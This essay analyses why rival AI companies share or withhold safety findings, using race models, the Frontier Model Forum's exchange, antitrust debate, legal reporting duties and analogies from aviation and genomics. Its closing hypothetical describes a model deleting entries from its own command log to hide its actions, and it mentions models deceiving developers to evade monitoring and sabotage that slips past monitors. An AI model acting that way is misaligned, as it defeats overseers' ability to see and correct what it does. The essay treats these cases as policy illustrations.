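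Companies may also misjudge who would gain more from sharing. People who run AI companies tend to believe that their own is ahead and so has more to give away. If each of two equal companies thinks that full sharing would cut its probability of clinching the race to 0.35, each expects a 0.366 chance of winning and refuses, although each would actually have a 0.42 chance.

Safety findings look easier to exchange. A better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users may not affect which company gets ahead, so companies could agree to share only such findings and each keep its competitive position and its other secrets.

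However, Strevens's teams want to share because sharing makes them more likely to succeed. If a safety finding doesn't change either company's chance of winning, each has a 0.375 chance with or without the agreement, so neither gains by signing. To sign, the companies would need some other reason to want each other's models to be safe.

### Accidents at a rival

A scientist usually loses nothing when a rival's experiment fails. An AI company could lose a great deal if a rival's model caused a disaster, because governments might shut down the whole industry, or the disaster might destroy the company too. A company that cares only about its own profits should therefore share a finding if

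Δp × L > E,

where Δp is the resulting fall in the chance of a disaster, L is what the disaster would cost the company, and E is the competitive edge it gives up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would wipe out an AI company worth £200 billion, and that sharing a safety method with a rival would lower the chance of such a disaster by 1 percentage point. Sharing is then worth £2 billion to the company. If the competitive advantage from keeping the method secret is worth £1 billion, the company should share it even if the rival gives it nothing in return.

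If a company's safety method gives it an edge worth £3 billion, it should not be the only one to share. But suppose its rival is worth the same and has an equally useful method. Any edge that one company gives up by sharing goes to the other.

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | Both gain £4 billion | Company loses £1 billion, rival gains £5 billion |
| Company keeps quiet | Company gains £5 billion, rival loses £1 billion | No change |

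Rival AI companies deciding whether to share safety findings face another prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from a binding agreement to share, because the competitive advantages they gave each other would cancel out and both kinds of disaster would become less likely.

An agreement can still fail if the exchange is too unequal. If the company gives up an edge worth £7 billion and receives one worth £1 billion, plus extra safety worth £4 billion, it loses £2 billion. It would sign only if the rival covered that loss.

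Most of the cost of a disaster could fall on people outside the industry. Suppose sharing a safety method lowered the probability of a £20 trillion disaster by 1 percentage point. The expected benefit to the world would be £200 billion, but the company would count only its own £2 billion share. Acting alone, it would keep the method secret to protect a £3 billion competitive advantage, even though most of that advantage is profit that would otherwise go to its rival.

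The condition also assumes that a rival's accident is bad for the company. If a rival's model deletes its customers' files, those customers may switch to the company. L is negative if they do, and the company then has a reason to withhold its findings. It has a self-interested reason to share them only when the damage spreads to the rest of the industry.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a Cold War precedent, in which information about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons was shared with the USSR. These devices make a bomb less likely to go off by mistake without making it more powerful, so a country can gain by helping its enemy fit them. According to the paper, if one state solved the alignment problem and shared the solution, others would probably adopt it. That is plausible, but less so if the solution makes a model slower or less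 useful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of an enormous disaster may not make companies careful. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out, whatever its size, when a player compares deploying a system with waiting. This is a good warning against relying on fear alone, but the cancellation shouldn't carry over to sharing, because a company that gives away a working safety method changes the probability of the catastrophe.

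### Findings that also help to build products

The argument for a safety agreement assumes that companies can separate safety findings from capability findings. That is hard to do for training from human feedback. Under an agreement to share all safety findings, a company that discovered this method would have had to give competitors the basis of a very profitable product. A rival with more users could have collected more feedback and gained more from the method. That could easily have reduced the discoverer's chance of winning the race enough to make it refuse to share it.

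Companies may not know in advance which safety findings will prove commercially valuable. They could promise to share safety research while it looks commercially useless, then reclassify whatever proves valuable as product research. Outsiders would have trouble objecting, since the method would in fact have improved the company's products.

A safety method can also help a rival compete without making its model any more capable. Suppose a rival is holding back a powerful model because it cannot stop the model from helping people make weapons. A good safeguard might let the rival start selling the model months earlier. This problem is worst when safety concerns are delaying a release, so stricter rules could make companies more reluctant to share the methods needed to comply.

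The two kinds of research can often still be separated. Competitors who read that a monitoring system missed an act of sabotage learn what to look for, but not how to train a better model. The premise seems reasonable for warnings and most tests, doubtful for safeguards, and often false for training methods.

### Openness and the speed of the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He thought outside scrutiny might help safety research most, because developers get less objective feedback about whether a system is safe than about what it can do.

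Bostrom was much more worried about publishing code and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, companies differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the leader. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a company with a year's lead can do that work and still release first, but a company with a month's lead would be overtaken. The same is true of any safety measure that makes a system slower. He thought openness was less dangerous early on, because other developers would probably learn those ideas anyway before the final stage.

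He also pointed out that systems built from the same code may share the same flaw. Systems that rely on the same safety method could also share a flaw, which is a reason to publish the evidence for the method and its known failures along with the method itself.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives some theoretical support to the worry about closer competition. In its model, dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

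*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion about publishing capability research. Gan considers three companies racing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. A company that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving sooner but bears only a third of the industry's loss from the added danger.

If all three companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead. One company's extra research would also move the shared frontier only a third as far, so its benefit from arriving sooner would shrink in line with its share of the danger. The companies would then slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In Gan's main scenario, this stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent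 is an assumption taken from an AI forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

The result also requires complete and immediate publication. A delay would give the publisher a head start, and private research would restart the race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the papers too. Partial openness could help competitors catch up without removing anyone's reason to hurry, so Bostrom's warning probably fits real companies better.

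Sharing safety findings should make safety research more productive, but companies might respond by taking more risks. In Gan's model, if safety research became a quarter more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Faster racing also cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain from larger improvements.

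Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that faster safety progress can instead encourage firms to slow down. In their model, two firms are safe while they stay behind a safety threshold that advances at a steady speed. Beyond it, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing with the threshold.

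Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival's does, and the risk beyond the threshold is a constant 0.4 per unit of time. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. At 70 per cent of top speed, both are equilibria. At 85 per cent, only pacing is.

In both models, better safety research lowers the risk at a given speed, but companies respond by slowing down in Fudenberg and Koh's model and speeding up in Gan's. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can avoid the danger completely by staying behind the threshold, and faster safety progress reduces the growth they give up by doing so. Gan's companies always face some danger, and with better safety knowledge a month's delay removes less of it, so they have less reason to wait.

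### What companies learn about each other

A safety paper can reveal how capable a company's model is, which may change how rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI and finds that this kind of information can be dangerous. Each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

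Their formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's success is as bad as a disaster | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| A rival's success is half as bad as a disaster | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. If they already know their own, learning about each other's can make them safer when they are less hostile to one another. A leader that sees it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but one that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety level to stay in front.

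In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They found that public information about capabilities is less dangerous than private information unless small leads have a large effect on who wins. The race is also more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster, and this is when a company has most reason to give its rivals safety methods.

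When companies can react to each other over time, it also matters how soon they learn of each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only on release. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before release is short, because a long delay lets a firm that speeds up build a lasting lead before its rival notices.

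But greater openness does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms decide when to stop for good, and each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, both may prefer to wait for the other to go first. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, although even faster monitoring restores it.

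### Which findings companies should be willing to share

| Prediction | Kind of finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared freely | Warnings about dangers common to all developers, failed safety approaches, most tests | They give away little edge and may prevent a disaster that would hurt the whole industry |
| Shared only under contract | Safeguards and monitoring methods of similar value to each company | Each wants the other's methods but would rather not give up its own |
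| Not shared, unless someone pays | Alignment methods that greatly improve products or help one company much more than another; steps towards more capable models | The lost edge outweighs the company's share of the safety benefit |

Bad publicity can move a finding down this table. A company may gain very little by hiding a flaw in its own model from competitors but a lot by hiding it from customers, so E should also include the cost of bad publicity. A finding that prevents only small, contained failures may also stay secret, because a company can profit from its rivals' mistakes.

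An agreement could do most to change what companies publish in the case shown in the middle row. For it to work, the companies would have to agree on what counts as a safety finding before anyone knew what a particular finding was worth, and each would need some way to tell whether the others were withholding findings.

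## What arrangements could make sharing safety findings pay?

AI companies already have an agreement to exchange safety information privately. They made it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. To judge an arrangement like this, we need to know who gets a reward and for what, who checks that the shared information is useful, what the company gives up by sharing, and how someone could get the reward without earning it.

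### A private exchange

All the Forum's members signed the agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information that they may share:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting round its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
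- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving safeguards, evaluations and safety research. A company that learns about a flaw may therefore use the information to repair its model, but not to build a better product. This restriction is a sensible way to handle dual-use findings, but it is hard to enforce because a repair may also improve the product. The narrow scope is also an antitrust safeguard, since competitors who discuss only flaws and threats have less opportunity to coordinate prices.

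In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could be innocent or dangerous. The report doesn't give the number of findings each company contributed or the number of flaws the others fixed as a result, and the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how actively members use the exchange.

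A company that contributes findings is rewarded with the findings others contribute. That can work among six companies that deal with one another repeatedly, because they will notice if one of them takes findings without contributing any. But the researcher who found the flaw gets no public credit. Specialists at rival companies may learn that she is good at her job, which is roughly the reputation a sixteenth-century mathematician had before he published anything.

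The agreement also leaves out much of alignment research. The "safety protocols" suggest that members share some methods, but the three categories don't cover a new way of training a model to be honest or a report that a promising approach failed.

### Cooperation against copying

The companies have a stronger shared interest in stopping other developers from copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help detect distillation by Chinese competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, US authorities estimate that the practice costs American companies billions of dollars a year in lost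 revenue.

Suppose, with invented figures, that copying costs each company £2 billion a year and that pooling their lists of suspicious accounts would cut this by a tenth, saving each company £200 million. The lists don't help anyone build a better model, so a company gives up almost nothing by sharing its own and would do so even if it cared only about its profits.

Even so, the cooperation seems to have been limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, which he blamed on antitrust law. If lawyers are that cautious when the companies' interests coincide, they will probably be at least as cautious about safety methods that could change who wins customers.

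### Would antitrust protection help?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes Meserole's testimony, argues that legal uncertainty is a central obstacle. US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and a company that asks for an official opinion may wait months. The article supports a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, which its authors helped shape. The bill would protect companies that share information or help one another with six kinds of risk, including weapons development, the theft of models and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off. A company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address such a risk.

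The bill protects assistance as well as information, so it could plausibly cover both a method for monitoring models and a warning that monitoring had failed. There is a precedent in cybersecurity. US regulators said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote explicit protection into law the following year. Just Security concedes that this protection may not have changed much about what was legal, but says it made companies far more certain about what the law allowed.

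Others doubt that companies need the protection. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission also questioned the companies' sincerity.

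Much of this criticism concerns agreements to slow down AI development, which would affect what customers can buy. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit over one such alleged agreement. The bill would also protect some coordinated delays if companies notified the Justice Department first. A law that covered only sharing safety findings would be harder to abuse and should attract less opposition.

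Antitrust protection also wouldn't make companies want to share. If the law is the main obstacle, sharing should increase soon after Congress grants that protection. If it doesn't, competition was probably the main reason companies weren't sharing.

### Rewards for researchers

Most of the rewards that encourage academics to publish could be adapted for researchers inside AI companies.

| Arrangement | Status | Who checks | Cost to the company | How someone could game it |
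|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractual right to publish safety findings | Extrapolated from drug companies | An arbitrator | Less control over what comes out | Managers call a safety finding product research |
| Promotion for tools, tests and written-up failures | Extrapolated from universities | Managers, with outside referees | Staff time | Researchers write many trivial reports |
| Prizes | Exist on a small scale | Judges | Little, unless an entry reveals a trade secret | Entrants hide early steps until they can win the main prize |
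| Grants with a duty to share | Exist | The funder | Little, since most recipients work elsewhere | Recipients share late or incompletely |
| A dedicated journal or review venue | Conferences and online forums do part of this | Reviewers | Staff time | A small group of friends review one another |
| Dated commitments | The technology exists; a deadline for revealing the content is an extrapolation from computer security | Anyone who has the file | Little until the author reveals it | Someone commits to contradictory claims and reveals only the right one |
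| Acceptance before the results are known | Exists in psychology and medicine | A journal | Staff time | Researchers run the study first, then submit a plan |

A right to publish would matter most because the other rewards are useless to a researcher whose employer won't let her publish. A contract could allow her to publish any safety finding unless the company gave written reasons against it within 30 days. Managers could then no longer stop a paper by doing nothing, as they usually can now. The company might recover some of the cost through lower salaries, since many of the biologists Stern surveyed seemed willing to accept less pay for the freedom to publish. It could still require researchers to remove instructions that would help criminals.

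The prize for an early step must be large enough to make sharing it worthwhile. If the second step of a project pays £1 million, and the two steps are equally hard, as in Anna and Ben's race, the first has to pay at least £500,000. If the first step takes half as long as the second, Banerjee and colleagues show that £250,000 is enough, because a researcher who hides her result can expect her rival to catch up sooner.

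In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, paid a total of $274,000 for proposals on how to elicit the knowledge stored in a model. It rewarded promising ideas without waiting for a complete solution. But prizes this size are far smaller than what a successful product can earn. If the second step leads to a product worth £100 million, the prize for the first step would have to be £50 million, so prizes are best suited to findings that nobody expects to sell.

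Banerjee and colleagues also show that it can help if some researchers commit in advance to sharing every step. With suitable rewards, sharing becomes the only stable outcome if this group as a whole is better at each step than any single competitor outside it. Universities and nonprofits could make this commitment, although one large AI company may be stronger than all of them together on work that needs a lot of computing power.

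Grants mostly pay for new work by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says the Forum and its partners allocated more than $10 million through the AI Safety Fund, some of it for a test of models' virology knowledge. A public test like this is useful to every developer, but the grants don't lead companies to share what they already know.

### Dating a finding without revealing it

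A researcher who can't publish yet may still want to prove when she made a discovery. She can run her report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and post the string. Changing a single comma in the report would produce a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the report. When she later releases the file, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. This is more reliable than Galileo's use of anagrams, since Kepler was able to rearrange the letters of one into a different message.

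A commitment has the anagram's main weakness, however. It lets a scientist date a claim without revealing it, and in Heesen's model she then gains by withholding the claim to keep her lead. Alignment researchers could avoid this by giving credit for a commitment only if its author reveals the content within, say, 90 days. Security researchers often give a software company about that long to repair a flaw before they publish it. A public register of all a researcher's commitments, including those she never revealed, would also deter her from making ten contradictory predictions and revealing only the correct one.

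A dated commitment helps when an employer delays publication but not when it refuses, because the employee still needs permission to release the file. It would be most useful for flaws, which have to stay secret for a while anyway. A journal could add scoop protection, so that a researcher who waited for a flaw to be fixed could still publish her paper if someone else published without waiting.

### Credit for failures

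Unpublished failures can be useful, as an example from chemistry shows. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes a model that learned from records of chemical reactions, including failed ones. The conditions it recommended for making new materials worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions chosen by human experts.

Some journals now review a study's plan and agree to publish the results whatever they are. An alignment journal could do the same for tests of promising safety methods. This would suit planned experiments better than failures that researchers run into by accident. Those failures may need only a one-page write-up and a public place to post it. OpenAI's alignment blog already accepts work of roughly that length.

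### Companies that test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes.

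Mutual testing has advantages over a company's report on itself. The tester is an expert with a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and news coverage is about both companies rather than one. Each company also learns something about its own model that its staff may have missed. The testing mainly takes staff time, though it also risks an embarrassing result.

If two companies test each other's models, each might go easy on the other for fear of what the other might publish next. Each might also choose tests on which its own models do well. An independent body could reduce both problems by choosing the tests and running them on every company's models at once. Mutual testing reveals flaws and spreads testing methods, but a company can take part without explaining how it trains its models.

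Published scores, such as the Future of Life Institute's grades for information sharing, give companies that share more a better reputation. But if a score counted papers, a company could raise it by splitting its work into more of them, and the score would not reflect findings the company withheld. Medicine offers a partial solution. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, which made missing results easier to spot. An AI company could likewise register its planned safety tests with an auditor, who would later report how many of the results it had published, for example 18 of 20. The company could still get around this by running its riskiest tests without registering them.

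### What the law requires

Legal duties don't offer a reward. They make silence more expensive, and so far they mostly concern incidents.

| | Incidents | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Large developers publish a general account of how they manage catastrophic risks, and may remove trade secrets |
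| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that sign report serious incidents to regulators, with first reports due in 2 to 15 days | Regulators receive a detailed account; the public may get a summary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadline | No duty to share them |

The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Paris Call is weaker. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

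None of the three requires a company to explain a safety method in enough detail for a competitor to use it. Even the incident reports go mainly to officials. California keeps them out of its public records, although from 2027 the state office must publish an anonymised annual summary. A competitor whose model has the same flaw may therefore hear about it late and in vague terms.

The most obvious way to game a reporting duty is to interpret "incident" narrowly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, far less than a company could lose from bad publicity, though the company would look much worse if the concealment came out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell their competitors less about flaws if doing so creates a duty to report them to a regulator. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is sound, and lawmakers could address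 it by stating that a voluntary exchange doesn't by itself trigger a report.

### Buying a method for everyone

A law that forced companies to publish their best safety methods would give them less reason to develop such methods. A government could instead pay companies for their methods and then publish them. The French state did this in 1839 with the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. It gave Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner pensions for life in return for the details of the process, which it then published.

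Paying for alignment methods in this way is an extrapolation, but the figures are encouraging. Any payment above £1 billion would make sharing worthwhile for the company that kept a method secret to protect a £3 billion advantage, and the world would gain £200 billion.

The government would face Arrow's disclosure paradox, because it couldn't judge a method's value before seeing it and would have little reason to pay afterwards. A panel bound to secrecy could test the method first, and the government could withhold part of the money until other developers had got it to work. Companies would have strong reason to exaggerate what the secret was worth to them, and might start holding back findings that they would otherwise have published for free. Daguerre drove a hard bargain too, and his agent patented his process in England days before France gave it away.

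### Pilots, genomes and self-driving cars

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons for others. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if it involved no crime or accident.

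The scheme works because it rewards the person who knows about the mistake, and because the body that receives the reports has no power to punish her. Since pilots choose what to report, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. An alignment researcher has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, so she would also need protection against dismissal. SB 53 provides some such protection for employees who report catastrophic risks. Her anonymity would also be harder to protect than a pilot's, because there are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier AI companies.

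The public project to sequence the human genome used funding, rather than protection, to get laboratories to share their data. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, the leaders of the main laboratories agreed to release any stretch of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters within a day. Their funders made this a condition of support. Anyone could check a public database to see whether a laboratory had complied, and each laboratory needed its next grant more than a head start on one stretch of DNA.

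Under the Bermuda rules, outsiders could analyse the laboratories' data and publish first. In 2003 funders and scientists therefore asked users to let the laboratories publish the first overall analysis, so credit still mattered. The rules also didn't bind Celera, which had its own money, and AI companies are mostly in the same position. Similar rules could work for safety tests that governments pay for, where the results come in a standard form, but they would have little effect on research that a company funds itself.

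Self-driving car companies show what can happen without either protection or pressure from funders. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who worked with crash and near-crash data, each at a different organisation. All of them saw benefits in sharing, and they did not regard privacy as a serious barrier, since companies already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may serve partly as an excuse for not sharing. That is a good reason to be a little suspicious when AI companies say antitrust law stops them from sharing safety findings.

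The interviewees worried most that the data would reveal how their companies worked. A collection of near-crashes shows what a company counts as dangerous, how it organises its machine learning, where its cars fail and who might be liable. Finding the important moments in so many recordings is also expensive, and one company employed 600 or 700 people to label its data. Regulators require crash reports, but in so little detail that engineers can't learn much from them.

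The study was small and recruited people through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are, but its proposed remedies are still useful. Companies could share a simulated version of a dangerous situation without revealing how their own cars handle it, much as an AI company can publish a test without publishing its training methods. Several interviewees were more willing to share data with universities, which would improve their company's reputation without helping a direct competitor as much. A university could play the same role for AI companies if it insisted on the right to publish.

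### One flaw, three arrangements

Suppose a researcher finds that her company's model sometimes deletes entries from the record of its own commands. She discovers this in a test designed to find out whether the model will hide what it does. Two competitors' models probably have the same flaw. The company is worth £200 billion, and a disaster caused by any of the models would wipe it out. (The figures are invented.)

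If the company shares its finding with the two competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, their repairs reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth £200 million to the company. Sharing costs it £20 million in staff time and a slight loss of competitive advantage, so it gains £180 million.

Under SB 53 the company probably wouldn't have to report anything. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. The exception is sensible because companies might otherwise stop running such tests. If the model had deleted the entries during ordinary work, and in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, the company would have had to tell the state office within 15 days, but its competitors would still not have received the details.

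The third possibility is a joint test of all three companies' models, with published results. Smaller developers can then repair their models too, which raises the safety benefit to £240 million. Bad publicity costs the company £100 million and the test costs £20 million, leaving a gain of £120 million. If the company published the flaw on its own, without a joint test, customers might switch to competitors that had reported nothing. Bad publicity could then cost it £400 million, leaving an overall loss of £160 million.

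| | Who learns about the flaw | Company's expected gain | Researcher's public credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange | Two competitors | £180 million | None |
| Report under SB 53 | Nobody, because no report is due | £0 | None |
| Joint published test | Everyone | £120 million | A share of the paper |
| Publishing alone | Everyone | −£160 million | The whole paper |

The company would choose the Forum, while the researcher and everyone outside the Forum would be better off with a published result. The companies could do both by exchanging the finding in private, spending 90 days on repairs and then publishing the joint test. A dated commitment would protect the researcher's claim in the meantime. If a repaired flaw attracts only half as much bad publicity as an unrepaired one, the company gains £170 million, which is £10 million less than it would gain by staying silent. A company that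 expected the paper to help it hire a few good researchers might well make up the difference.
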